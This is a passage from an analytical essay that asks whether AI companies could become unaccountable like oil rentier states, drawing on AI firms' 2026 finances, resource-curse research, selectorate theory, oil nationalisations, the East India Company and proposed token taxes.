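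The leading AI company has changed over time, whereas no country has overcome Saudi Arabia's advantage in oil fields by hiring better geologists. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, called OpenAI the clear market leader in mid-2023, with Google close behind and Anthropic a smaller player. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had more revenue than OpenAI, subject to the caveat about how the two companies count it.

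Part of the reason is that competitors can copy what works instead of having to discover it themselves. They can hire people who know how a model was trained, and they can learn a good deal from the model's answers. Vipra and Korinek mention Alpaca, an early model whose developers trained it on the output of a closed commercial one.

Natural resources can fail this test too. Around 1900, nitrate and iodine from the northern desert supplied about half of the Chilean state's revenue. Then German chemists found a way to make nitrogen compounds from air, and within a few decades the nitrate industry had collapsed. Chile still had the nitrate but earned little rent from it. Chile had years before the substitute arrived, but an AI company may have only months before competitors copy its product.

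### Where buyers can go

Oil buyers can choose among many sellers, but this doesn't hurt Saudi Arabia much. The economist David Ricardo explained why in 1817, using farmland. The price of grain has to cover the cost of growing it on the worst land anyone still farms, so the owner of better land gets the difference as rent. Likewise, the price of oil has to cover the costs of much more expensive producers, so the owner of a low-cost field keeps the difference. Competition doesn't remove this rent because nobody can create more low-cost fields.

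The AI equivalent of the worst land still in use is the cheapest model that can do the job. This is often an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without paying its developer. Vipra and Korinek give the example of LLaMA 2, which Meta made free for commercial use in July 2023. Suppose an open-weight model can do 65 per cent of a buyer's coding tasks, and the strongest commercial model can do 85 per cent at ten times the cost.

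Whether a buyer would pay for the stronger model depends on what a failure costs. If a failed task costs the buyer H in an engineer's time, then

Highest price for the stronger model = price of the weaker model + (0.85 − 0.65) × H

If the open-weight model costs 20 cents a task and a failure costs $50, the seller of the stronger model could charge up to $10.20 a task. If a new open-weight model reached an 80 per cent success rate at the same price, that limit would fall to $2.70, even though the seller's own model was as useful as ever. If a failure cost only $5 in the original case, the limit would be $1.20, which is less than the $2 that the stronger model costs, so the buyer would choose the open-weight one.

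AI could transform the economy without making its developers into rentiers, because a seller's rent comes from being better than the alternative. An AI that does the work of a thousand engineers earns its maker very little if another company gives away one that does the work of 990. But where mistakes are expensive, a small advantage is worth a lot, so buyers will keep paying for the best model even when open-weight models are available.

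The accounts already show some pressure on prices. Price reductions on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Revenue still grew by $5.4 billion, roughly a tenth less than it would have grown without them. OpenAI's growth in the same quarter came with what The Straits Times calls "aggressive price cuts". A company that has to cut prices even while selling at a loss is in a very different position from an oil state.

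Anthropic's customers also have more leverage than its growth suggests. Its five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Nearly half of its revenue came through online marketplaces owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all sell competing AI. If one of these three decided to promote its own models, that could hurt Anthropic more than losing many thousands of small subscribers.

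### Who earns the rent now

Nvidia's accounts look much more like those of an oil producer. It kept 74.8 cents of each dollar of sales after the direct costs of its products, and about 67 cents after its other operating costs. Some of that is a normal return on capital. But even if investors had a trillion dollars in the business and needed 10 per cent a year on it, their return would take only $25 billion of the quarter's $77.5 billion operating income, and most of the rest, before tax, would be rent.

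Nvidia can also return money to shareholders, which OpenAI can't. It returned $28.1 billion in a single quarter through dividends and share buybacks, and has board approval to buy back another $227.3 billion of its shares.

This may not be a lasting rent. Nvidia has to keep designing better chips, so part of its margin may be another quasi-rent. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall to between 71 and 72 per cent next quarter. Its commitments to buy supplies have grown from $279 billion to $390 billion, which should eventually make chips less scarce. The US securities regulator is also investigating its accounting.

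Nvidia is also not an automated AI company, and its staff still have considerable bargaining power. If its profits made its leaders less accountable, the cause would be the money rather than staff losing that power. Most of the companies that might come to need few people are buyers. They pay much of their income to cloud companies, which spend a lot of it on chips.

Anthropic's bills will get larger, as it has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Tully counts $630 billion in seven contracts and reports that Anthropic can't cancel 70 per cent of it. That is $441 billion, or six and a half years of sales at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic must pay it whether or not it needs the computers, which makes its position closer to a tenant's than a landowner's.

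These commitments keep investors important. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its November share sale, the most any company ever had, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Cirrone and Chu (2026) write in *Anthropic's $1.3 trillion debut buys time to pay down future AI bills* that the money covers the first year of its computing costs. In *Anthropic is public, now comes the hard part*, Phillips (2026) expects shareholders to watch whether the company can stop needing constant new capital.

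But investors have less leverage once they have handed over the money. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, before the share sale. In the first half of the year, its operations generated about $3.45 billion in cash after spending on equipment. A company in that position could defy new investors for some time. It will probably need to raise money from investors again, but only because the contracts run for years. Its leaders know about that need when they decide how to treat current investors.

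### How a rent could still form

The best argument that AI companies could become rentiers rests on the cost of reaching the frontier. Vipra and Korinek point out that a leading model is very expensive to train but cheap to supply to each additional customer. Because a company with more customers can spread the training cost more thinly, the market tends towards a natural monopoly, in which one company can serve everybody more cheaply than two could. Scarce data, computing power and talent also keep newcomers out. Vipra and Korinek expect intense competition among weaker models, but only one or a few sellers of the most capable ones.

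High costs can create a rent. Suppose customers of frontier models pay $50 billion a year more than the models cost to run, and the sellers share this equally. Staying at the frontier costs each seller $15 billion a year, including a normal return. Three sellers would get $16.7 billion each and make a rent of $1.7 billion. A fourth would reduce each share to $12.5 billion, so it stays out. If the cost of staying at the frontier doubled to $30 billion, two sellers would get only $25 billion each, so the market would support only one, which would earn a rent of $20 billion.

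The costs that now seem to show that AI companies earn no rent could therefore help the surviving companies earn one later. OpenAI's losses may be a sign that no AI company can earn a rent, or they may come from spending to outlast its competitors. Its accounts would look the same either way until a company drops out.

The example assumes that sellers don't undercut each other, but in 2026 they did. It also leaves out the cheaper models behind the frontier, which limit what even a single seller could charge. Vipra and Korinek say that the advantages of moving first require large and continuing investment, so their argument better supports the prediction that there will be few sellers than the prediction that those sellers will make easy money. Three years after they wrote in 2023, several companies are still competing at the frontier, though few others could afford to.

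A second way a company could earn a rent is through a lead that grows by itself. If AI does most of the research on the next AI, the company with the best model may improve fastest, and its competitors may never catch up. In Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, this is the company's core business plan, and Anthropic says it will lose to competitors if the plan fails. In the arithmetic above, d would fall towards zero for the winner. Drago's critic allowed for this exception, in which a single company takes the lead and keeps it.

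Buyers of Anthropic's shares seem to be betting on large future rents, though share prices can be badly wrong. The company had raised about $141 billion by October, by Mowshowitz's count, and the share sale took the total to around $220 billion. The stock market valued it at $1.3 trillion. If investors expected only a normal return on the money that went in, they would have no reason to pay so much more for the company. Some of the difference rewards the risk that early investors took.

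The third possibility is that a company could keep its best model for itself and use it to trade, invent drugs, or run businesses that compete with its former customers. Vipra and Korinek worry about a milder version, in which developers use their strength in AI models to take over the markets for products built with those models. Competition between model sellers would then do little to restrain the company, because it would earn its money elsewhere.

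However, a company that uses AI internally gives up sales, because the chips running its own projects can't serve customers. In the second quarter Anthropic earned about $2.07 in sales for each dollar it spent on computing, so moving a dollar's worth of computing away from customers would have cost it at least $2 in sales on average. The company would gain only if its own use were worth more. It would still have to sell something, whether medicines or shares, to pay for the chips. And it would earn a rent only if competitors couldn't do the same with their models.

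### Signs that a rent is forming

Rising revenue wouldn't be enough to show that AI income is a rent, since OpenAI and Anthropic already have rising revenue without much profit. One very profitable year wouldn't be enough either, because the profit might only repay the cost of a successful model.

The clearest sign that AI income is a rent would be a company that cut its spending on new models and kept its customers. An oil producer that stopped exploring would still have years of income from its existing fields. So far, no leading AI company has been willing to cut its spending this way. Weaker evidence would be high operating margins, after counting training and stock pay as costs, that last through several generations of models. That evidence would be stronger if the margins also survived a competitor's release of a better model.

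Prices also help show whether AI income is a rent. As chips and software improve, the cost of running a model of a given ability falls, and if competition works, prices should fall too. If a seller kept its prices up while its costs fell, even with open-weight models only slightly behind, it would have some power over its customers that the quality of its product couldn't explain.

An AI company would also lose one of its main reasons to listen to shareholders if it stopped raising capital, paid for its own computing and began returning cash to them, as Nvidia does. How managers use such cash is a separate question, on which there is a good deal of research.

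Internal use would be the hardest to detect, because a company that stopped selling its best model would have no price or customers for outsiders to track. They would need to know how much of its computing power the company kept for its own use and how much it earned from the results.

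## The case that a company leader lacks a ruler's powers

Even if an AI company earned a large and lasting rent, its leader would still be subject to the police, the army, the tax collectors and the judges. The ruler of an oil state commands the first three and often chooses the judges. A chief executive who loses a dispute over money has to pay, without a king's option of changing the law or arresting the other party.

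*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) compares the AI and oil industries at length and notes the same difference between companies and states. Under the classic definition it cites, a state claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of force within a territory. A company may be headquartered in a territory but has no sovereign territory of its own.

Companies have some choice about whose laws they live under. A powerful one can use one legal system as leverage against another, but it can't opt out of all of them. Davis (2026), in *Does SpaceX herald a new era of corporate dictatorship?*, recounts how a Delaware court stopped the carmaker Tesla from giving its chief executive, Elon Musk, a $56 billion pay package that shareholders had approved. Texas then changed its company law in ways that suited him, and both Tesla and SpaceX, Musk's rocket and AI company,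 are now incorporated there.

### Exit and voice

In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people let down by an organisation can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. Citizens mostly have to rely on voice, because leaving a country means finding another that will admit them and often giving up a job, a home and a language. Leaving a company is much easier, since an engineer can resign, a customer can switch to another model, and a shareholder can sell within minutes.

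But exit only puts pressure on leaders who need what people take with them when they leave. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railways, which kept running badly even though customers could send goods by lorry. The customers who cared most about good service left, so the railways lost their most vocal critics, and the government covered the financial losses. A large enough rent could protect a company's leader in the same way.

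Staff therefore gain little leverage over an automated company by leaving, whereas customers who leave reduce its revenue. Investors' leverage is somewhere in between. When a shareholder sells, somebody else buys the shares and the company keeps the money it originally raised. But a falling share price makes raising new money more expensive, which would matter much more to a company with Anthropic's computing bills than to one that could fund itself.

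Shareholders, unlike most employees, can also vote, but Davis considers their votes mostly ceremonial because the board nominates the candidates for its own seats and they almost always run unopposed. One exception came in 2021, when a tiny investment firm, Engine No. 1, got three of its candidates onto the board of the oil company Exxon with the support of three giant fund managers.

According to SpaceX's prospectus, only the holders of a majority of the votes in one class of shares can remove Musk as chief executive and chairman. He owns most of that class, so he can't be removed without his consent. Almost half of the technology companies that have listed on the stock market since 2020 have some form of unequal voting shares. Their other shareholders can sell their shares but have little say in how the company is run.

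Many of the people an AI company affects are not its staff, customers or shareholders. Someone whose employer replaces them with an AI company's software can't resign from that company or sell its shares. They can only put pressure on it through the government, so the argument that company leaders are weaker than rulers depends heavily on the government's willingness to act.

### How many people a leader has to satisfy

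It would be a mistake to think that company leaders start out answering to a great many people. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2024), in *Holding On To Power*, an extract from their book *The Dictator's Handbook*, argue that most of them need the support of about a dozen. Their account, selectorate theory, starts from the claim that nobody rules alone. Every leader survives by satisfying certain people, and what varies is how many of them there are and how easily the leader could replace them. The theory divides people into three groups, each of which is part of the one before:

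| Group | Soviet Union | Typical listed company |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal selectorate: everyone with a legal say in choosing the leader | All adult citizens | All shareholders, often millions |
| Real selectorate: those who actually choose | Voting members of the Communist Party | Large individual and institutional shareholders |
| Winning coalition: those whose support the leader can't survive without | A small group within the party | Directors and a few senior managers, often no more than 10 to 15 people |

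A leader can offer supporters private rewards, which in a company means salaries, perks and stock options. The leader can also benefit everyone in the selectorate, such as by paying dividends or raising the share price. When the coalition is small, private rewards are much cheaper. Giving 12 people an extra $5 million each costs $60 million, while dividing the same sum among a million shareholders gives them only $60 each. That $60 million would be 0.3 per cent of a rent of $20 billion a year.

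A leader also benefits from having many people who could replace current supporters. Suppose a place in the coalition is worth $1 million a year and a rival would fill 12 places from 24 candidates. A supporter who deserts has a one-in-two chance of a place under the rival, worth $500,000 on average, so the leader has to offer at least that much to keep them. With 1,200 candidates, the chance would be one in a hundred, and the leader could keep the supporter for little more than $10,000. This example leaves out anything the rival pays supporters to desert, but it explains why Bueno de Mesquita and Smith group most listed companies with autocracies that have rigged elections. They argue that leaders of both can buy loyalty cheaply and spend most of the remaining money as they like.

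Their main corporate example is the computer maker Hewlett-Packard. When Carly Fiorina became chief executive in 1999, she inherited a board of 14 people she hadn't chosen, including three relatives of the founders. Two years later the board had 10 members, and she was planning a merger that some of the founders' heirs opposed. But the share price fell from about $53 just before her appointment to about $20 in early 2005, when the board forced her out. A director who owns a large block of shares gains more from a rising share price than from perks, so the coalition's membership matters as well as its size.

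If Bueno de Mesquita and Smith are right, most companies are not very accountable to begin with, so a rent would reduce their accountability less than the oil analogy suggests. This isn't reassuring, because it also means that a leader with a rent would need to spend little to stay in office.

A company leader can do much less to opponents than a dictator can. Of the 21 ministers Fidel Castro appointed after the Cuban revolution in January 1959, 12 had resigned or lost their posts by the end of the year, and Castro later had the former commander of his rebel army executed. A director who falls out with a chief executive may lose their board seat, but keeps any shares and can sue, talk to journalists or join a competitor.

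### How governments took the rent from oil companies

The oil industry offers a precedent for companies earning an enormous rent under other people's laws. Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, describe how a handful of large companies, the "Seven Sisters", took most of the rent from oil produced outside the West until the late 1960s. They owned or controlled the local firms that pumped the oil, and nearly all of the shipping and marketing. Even Aramco was an American company at the time. The Seven Sisters also set the prices for oil sold between parts of the same company, which let them book the profit outside the country that the oil came from.

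The foreign oil companies' position collapsed within about a decade. Demand for oil grew faster than new discoveries, the exporting countries began to act together through OPEC, and almost every oil exporter in the developing world seized foreign companies' assets, with seizures peaking between 1973 and 1976. Even governments reluctant to seize assets got better contracts. According to one estimate that Andersen and Ross cite, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974. State-owned companies now control about 90 per cent of the world's oil and gas reserves, according to Bauerle Danzman, Weinthal and colleagues (2021), in *Nationalizing Natural Resources*.

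The economist Raymond Vernon called what happened to the oil companies the "obsolescing bargain". Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004) set out his reasoning in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*. A foreign company gets good terms at first because it could invest somewhere else and has skills the country lacks. Once it has built its wells or mines, it can't take them away, and the government can hold them hostage. Local people also learn the business. The government then raises taxes or imposes new conditions, and may eventually take everything.

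The same could happen to a data centre. Suppose one costs $10 billion to build and will earn $3 billion a year above its running costs. Before construction, several countries may compete for it by promising low taxes. Once the company has spent the $10 billion, it might be able to recover only $2 billion by removing the chips and selling them elsewhere. The government could then take most of the yearly $3 billion before the company would do better to leave.

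Companies know this and try to protect themselves. Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal, in *Host-MNC Relations in Resource-Rich Countries*, point out that the risk gives a company a reason to influence the country's politics by any means it has. Allies can help. When Chile nationalised its American-owned copper mines in 1971, Kennecott had built alliances inside and outside the country and got nearly full compensation, while Anaconda had no domestic alliances and got nothing.

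### Which rulers seize companies

Mahdavi (2020), in *The Puzzle of Extractive Resource Nationalization*, asks why some rulers took over oil production while others left private companies to run it. He argues that weak rulers were more likely to take over, whereas earlier scholars thought strong rulers were, because they could cope with the risks. By his account, a ruler first learns, often through OPEC, that other countries have better contracts. A ruler who fears losing power soon then takes over the wells, because the state can pump more oil right away and spend the money on staying in office. A secure ruler expects to still be in power when the long-term costs arrive, such as those of neglected equipment and too little exploration, so prefers to leave the companies in charge.

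*Power Grab*, which opens with Mahdavi's chapter, attributes Saudi Arabia's decision to keep private ownership in 1949 to the strength of its government, and neighbouring Iran's decision to nationalise in 1951 to the weakness of its own. Bauerle Danzman and colleagues offer another explanation, that weak rulers nationalised because they couldn't get a better contract. A company that gives better terms to one country will face demands from the rest, so it may refuse them to a ruler who seems likely to fall anyway. Iran took over its oil only after the British company there had turned down new terms.

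A government short of money would pose the greatest threat to an AI company. Many governments could run short if automation reduced the number of people paying income tax. But seizing an AI company would be less useful than seizing an oil field, because the government would have to keep paying for new models, as the company did.

### Where the comparison with oil companies fails

The obsolescing bargain describes mines and oil wells better than technology. Eden and colleagues report that later studies found much weaker support for it among manufacturers, especially in high-technology industries. A company that keeps bringing in new technology remains useful to the country, and its knowledge is hard to copy. In Mexico, the government had the most bargaining power before foreign carmakers arrived, because they wanted access to its market. The carmakers had the advantage once they had become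 part of the local economy.

Another limit, according to Yew and colleagues, is that foreign oil companies came to a country to buy something it already had, while AI companies offer the resource themselves and present it as something any country can grow for itself. Yew and colleagues suspect that this presentation hides what the companies get in return, which may include land, electricity and data. The difference also changes what a government could seize. If it took over a foreign company's data centre, it would get the building and the chips, but not the people or systems abroad that produce the next model.

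Seizing foreign companies may also have become harder in general. Slaski (2021), in *Authoritarianism and Nationalizing Natural Resources*, wonders whether governments could repeat past takeovers, which often involved little compensation, now that they might face sanctions and stronger investment law. These obstacles mainly protect companies from foreign governments. A company's home government can reach the company's leaders, head office and often its main computers, and that government's main obstacle would be its own courts.

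So the oil precedent suggests that an AI company is more at risk from its home government than from the other countries where it operates. If the most profitable companies were all based in the United States and China, those two governments could claim much of the rent, and most others would struggle to get any.

### Taxing AI income

A government doesn't have to seize a company to take its income. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, expect governments to need a new source of revenue because most of what they collect now comes from taxes on work. They use a formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that such taxes can raise:

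Highest labour tax revenue ÷ GDP = (1 − α) / (1 + ε × (1 − α))

Here α is the share of national income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how much taxable work shrinks as taxes rise. If ε is 0.5 and capital's share is 40 per cent, labour taxes can raise at most 46 per cent of GDP. If automation increased capital's share to 90 per cent, the maximum would be less than 10 per cent.

Irwin and colleagues propose taxing tokens, the short pieces of text by which AI companies measure and bill the use of their models. With a 10 per cent tax, a company would pay 10 cents on each dollar's worth of tokens it sold. The customer's country would collect the tax, so a company couldn't avoid it by moving its data centres to a tax haven, and countries without AI companies would get some of the money.

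AI companies might under-report their sales, so the proposed tax would rely on the firms that rent them computers to check the figures. If that didn't work, officials would charge a standard amount for each type of model, an idea borrowed from Norway. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the companies' systems. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to use either of the first two methods reliably, and that the United States could block the tax abroad, as it tried to block European taxes on digital services by threatening tariffs.

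A token tax would miss much of the rent that AI companies earn. It would apply only to final consumers, so a business that bought AI to make its own products would pay nothing, and much of the AI companies' income comes from businesses. A company that kept its best model for itself would have no token sales from it to tax. The tax would also fall on companies that earned no rent, and they would probably pass some of it on to customers. If 100 million people paid $20 a month for AI, a 10 per cent tax would raise $2.4 billion a year, far too little to turn a large country into a rentier state.

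Irwin and colleagues warn that governments living on AI taxes would have the weak incentives of rentier states, and they want a token tax in place before that happens. But the more the tax raised, the more a government would depend on AI for its revenue. The paper also overstates its case when it claims that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, since the Gulf states provide generous public services.

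Oil's political effect seems to have depended on who received the rent. Andersen and Ross find that oil became an obstacle to democracy only after governments took the rent from the companies. If governments took most of the rent from AI, citizens would have more reason to worry about their rulers than about chief executives. Andersen and Ross measured governments, not companies, so we can't tell from their work whether the leaders of the Seven Sisters became less accountable while their companies still had the rent.

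### The East India Company

England's East India Company did have the powers of a ruler. It began as a trading business, but its charter allowed it to "wage war", according to the Lowy Institute's *Original corporate raiders*, and it built up an army that conquered much of India. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring regions. Its directors in London then controlled soldiers, territory and tax collectors.

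The people of Bengal paid taxes to the East India Company but got no say in how it ruled them, because the Company could take the money by force and its directors answered to distant shareholders. According to a timeline from the archive publisher AM Digital, a famine killed about a quarter of Bengal's population after several years of "rapacious" Company rule.

The British state sought a share of the East India Company's money almost at once. Under an Act of 1767, which appears in FIBIS's *East India Company Acts of Parliament*, it recognised the Company's new rights in exchange for a yearly payment, which gave the government a reason to protect the Company's income. Men who had grown rich in India also bought seats in Parliament and the influence of other members, and Parliament supported the Company in return.

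Parliament took control of the East India Company only after the Company ran short of money. UK Parliament's *Parliament and the East India Company* explains that a financial crisis at the Company in 1772 forced the government to step in. In exchange for a loan in 1773, the Company had to recognise the British state's ultimate authority over its Indian territories. Parliament also created a governor-general and a council of four to run them. An Act of 1784 then set up a Board of Control, with six members chosen by the government, to direct the Company's policies.

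The case supports the view that a state can bring even an armed company under control. But the Board of Control came 19 years after the grant of Bengal's taxes, and the Company kept its army and helped govern India until 1858, when the Crown took over both roles after a major rebellion. The timing fits the idea that leaders make concessions to those whose money they need. If Bengal's taxes had covered the Company's costs in 1772, Parliament would have had less to bargain with and perhaps less desire to act.

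An AI company today is in a weaker position than the East India Company in most respects. It has no army, and its leaders live within reach of the government's police, whereas the Company's officials in Bengal were months away by sea. But the Company could influence Parliament only with money, while an AI company might also supply the systems a government uses.

### When the government depends on the company

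A government that relies on a company's AI may hesitate to discipline the company. Suppose a tax office uses one company's models to check most returns and would need two years to switch to another supplier. Even if the company made no threat, a regulator who wanted to fine it would have to consider what might happen to tax collection if the company withdrew its service or stopped improving it.

Yew and colleagues note that cloud companies, which rent out computing over the internet, can cut off their clients. Microsoft did this to an Israeli military unit in 2025. They also describe how oil-producing countries still depended on foreign companies after nationalising their oil. Local staff had learned to operate particular suppliers' machines, but most of the engineering and research took place elsewhere. Nvidia now trains developers in several countries to use its products, which Yew and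 colleagues fear could create the same kind of dependence.

A company that cut off its home government would be taking an enormous risk, since the government could respond by seizing it. A foreign government could not seize it and may have to accept its terms. The danger to the home government is greater if dependence builds up slowly, so that on any given day it is easier to overlook the company's conduct than to confront it.

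Competition would help, because a government that could switch suppliers in a week would have little to fear from any one of them. The government could also keep enough of its own staff to run essential services without the company's models, although this would be expensive and might look wasteful for years.

The argument that a company leader lacks a ruler's powers depends on someone else controlling the police, the courts and the tax collectors. If those institutions came to run on one company's AI, that company's leader would still have no legal authority over them, but could make it very hard for them to function.

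## The case that rules set before the money arrives decide the outcome

Some scholars think the effect of oil money on politics depends on the institutions already in place. In their view, it makes an unaccountable government even less accountable but leaves a well-supervised one much as it was. If AI income works the same way, the outcome depends mostly on who could remove a company's leader before the money arrived, and whether the leader can change that rule afterwards.

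### Producers and grabbers

Mehlum, Moene and Torvik's *Institutions and the Resource Curse* models a country whose entrepreneurs can either run businesses or "grab". Grabbing means spending all their time trying to get a share of the resource money, for instance through political influence or corruption. Each entrepreneur does whichever pays better.

Institutions determine how much better grabbing pays. The model measures their quality as the resource money that reaches each producer divided by the resource money that reaches each grabber. At 0, the grabbers take everything. At 1, a producer gets as much as a grabber, so nobody gains by giving up a business. Everyone stays in business as long as

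Quality of institutions ≥ R / (R + P)

where R is the resource rent and P is the total profit that businesses would make if every entrepreneur ran one.

Suppose P is 80 and the rent is 20. The threshold is 0.2, and a country whose institutions score 0.3 has no grabbers. If an oil discovery raises the rent to 80, the threshold rises to 0.5, and some entrepreneurs leave their businesses to compete for oil money, even though the laws are the same. From then on, more oil makes the country poorer, because businesses depend on one another's spending and each one that closes lowers the profits of the rest.

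Institutions that cope with a small rent can fail with a large one. AI developers have earned little or no rent from selling models so far, so we can't learn much from how well their rules have worked.

Mehlum and colleagues tested their prediction on 87 countries, using growth in income per head between 1965 and 1990. They scored institutions from 0 to 1 on the rule of law, the quality of the bureaucracy, corruption, and the risk that the government would seize property or break contracts. At a score of 0.5, countries with resource exports larger by 10 per cent of national income tended to grow about 0.66 percentage points a year more slowly. The harm disappeared only above 0.93, which just 15 of the countries reached, including Norway, Canada and the United States.

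These results are about growth, not accountability, and they take institutions as given. *Cursed by Resources or Institutions?* (Mehlum, Moene and Torvik, 2006), a companion paper, discusses whether resources also make institutions worse. If they do, countries with bad institutions suffer a "double resource curse". This matters even more for companies, which can rewrite their rules more easily than most countries can, as Tesla and SpaceX did partly by moving to Texas.

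### Buying support with jobs

In *Political Foundations of the Resource Curse*, Robinson, Torvik and Verdier (2005) model a politician who wants to stay in office. Before an election, the politician decides how much of the country's oil to sell and how many supporters to hire for public jobs. The jobs produce nothing, but the people who get them expect to be fired if a rival wins, so they have a reason to vote for the politician who hired them.

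Suppose winning office is worth $10 billion in oil money to a politician. Hiring another 10,000 people would cost $300 million and raise the chance of winning by two percentage points. That gain is worth only $200 million, so the politician doesn't hire them. If the oil price doubles permanently and office becomes worth $20 billion, the same gain is worth $400 million, and the politician hires them.

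The outcome depends mainly on whether politicians can trade public jobs for support. If the civil service has to hire on merit, extra employees don't improve a politician's chances of staying in power, so he has no political reason to hire them, however much oil revenue there is. The boom then simply makes the country richer. Robinson and colleagues get the same result for a dictator, who in selectorate theory also has to keep supporters.

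Job security has one benefit in this model. A politician who may soon lose office sells the oil too fast, because a rival could get whatever is left in the ground. A lasting boom leads politicians to buy more support, and those who feel safer in office can sell the oil more slowly. Defenders of founder control make a similar argument about companies, that a leader nobody can remove is free to plan for the long term.

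In a later note with the same title, Robinson, Torvik and Verdier (2013) acknowledged an error. Their original formula counted the loss of a public job even for people who had never had one, and correcting it undermines their explanation of why politicians keep employing their supporters after winning. A simpler version of the model gives the same results, but it assumes that jobs win support instead of explaining why they do.

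In a company, the people whose support is worth buying are directors and senior managers. A rule that kept the leader from choosing directors or setting their pay would have the same effect as merit hiring in the model.

### Countries that had rules before oil

Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, compared how democratic 12 oil countries were with estimates of how democratic each would have been without its oil discoveries. They based each estimate on a weighted average of several countries without large oil discoveries, choosing the weights that best matched the oil country's earlier history. For India, for example, the weights were about 52 per cent for Japan and 43 per cent for Costa Rica.

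They measured change from the peak of discoveries, after which a country finds less new oil over time. They expected rulers who saw the supply shrinking to shut other people out of what was left, unless democratic institutions stopped them.

On average, democracy was 8 per cent lower in the countries studied than in their stand-ins. Vietnam's score stayed at −7 on a scale from −10 to 10 for thirty years, while its stand-in's rose to about 6. Brazil's score fell well behind its stand-in's but caught up after about ten years. Only India and Colombia had been highly democratic before the peak, and neither showed a statistically significant fall.

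The Intelligence Curse cites this as evidence that established democracies avoid harm after discovering oil. But two countries are weak evidence, and Colombia's score was about two points below its stand-in's after 25 years, a gap that could be due to chance. Malaysia had also been fairly democratic, but Masi and Ricciuti left it out of their conclusions because no blend of countries matched its history closely enough. Norway wasn't in the sample. A further test, which used the first large discovery instead of the peak, covered only six countries.

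Norway is nevertheless the standard example of a country whose institutions were ready for oil. Its oil fund now holds over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 for each citizen. Steinar Holden, a Norwegian economist whom Drago and Laine quote, says Norway had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, with a capable civil service, little corruption, reliable courts and a press that examined how the system worked. He finds it hard to say how far other countries could copy Norway's example.

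A Norwegian minister who wanted to spend the oil money on supporters would have had to get past parliament, the courts, officials and journalists, none of whom owed their positions to oil. But most of the government's revenue still came from Norwegians rather than from oil, so we can't tell from this case whether good institutions would have been enough without taxpayers' leverage.

Alaska adopted its rule shortly before most of its oil money arrived. It had earned about $900 million from selling drilling rights in 1969 and soon spent the money. In 1976, a year before the pipeline from its northern oil fields opened, voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of oil royalties into a savings fund. Since 1982 the state has used the fund's earnings to pay nearly every resident a yearly dividend.

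Alaska's constitution protects the principal of the state's oil fund but not the dividend paid to residents. To spend the principal, politicians would need the support of two-thirds of each house of the legislature and then a majority of voters. The dividend depends on ordinary law and the yearly budget. In 2016, when oil prices were low, the governor vetoed about half of the money for it, and the state's supreme court later upheld the veto. An AI company's published safety policy is like the dividend if its leaders can revise it themselves, while a charter clause they can't change alone is more like the fund.

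### Threats of revolt

Rulers sometimes share oil money even when no rule requires it. Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which were both desperately poor in the 1970s and then each spent decades under a single autocrat. Both had resource rents slightly above $8,000 a head between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell by 94 per cent, from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell by 59 per cent, from 263 to 109. The levels aren't directly comparable, because child mortality normally includes deaths up to the age of five and infant mortality only those in the first year.

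Eibl and Hertog argue that oil rulers provide for their people when they fear a mass movement that could overthrow them. In the 1960s, Oman's Sultan Said refused to share the new oil money. His 1968 budget gave 75 per cent to defence and about 2 per cent to health and education combined. He thought schooling encouraged rebellion, and told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people."

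A rebellion in the south then grew into a campaign to take over the whole country. In July 1970 Qaboos deposed his father, the sultan, with British backing and began building schools and clinics within days. The number of schoolchildren rose from 750 in June to 10,000 by the end of the year. Army spending also grew, because there was enough oil money for both.

Only some threats have this effect. Rulers tend to fight separatists, who want to leave the country and are unlikely to be satisfied by better hospitals. A movement that wants to take over the central government needs support across the country, and a ruler can compete for that support by providing for everyone. In Eibl and Hertog's worldwide comparison, secondary school enrolment in the following 15 years was 15 percentage points higher in oil-rich countries that faced such a movement than in those that didn't.

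Cammett, Diwan and Leber (2018), in *Is Oil Wealth Good or Bad for Private Sector Development?*, similarly expect rulers to share oil money with each group in proportion to the threat it poses. They add that if a political settlement that predates the oil reassures people that the ruler will share the money, the country may be peaceful enough to develop its oil fully. On this account, rules influence both the size of the rent and who benefits from it.

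None of this made rulers more accountable. Qaboos built schools but remained an absolute monarch. Eibl and Hertog expect rulers to prefer welfare to representative institutions because oil lets them hand out benefits without giving up control.

Drago and Laine give three reasons to doubt that threats of revolt would help people against rulers equipped with AI. First, a ruler who gives in still has no economic reason to care about the population. Second, the ruler could return to repression later. Third, AI could help the state detect nearly every serious threat, and cheap, effective drones could defeat an armed uprising.

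Eibl and Hertog expect rulers to keep the welfare programmes they concede, partly because cutting them would give opponents something to rally around. But that risk deters only a ruler who still has opponents to fear. If AI removed that fear, the programmes would be much easier to cut.

### Who can remove the leader of an AI company

If a leader no longer feared a walkout, the company's formal rules would matter more. Those rules differ widely among AI developers.

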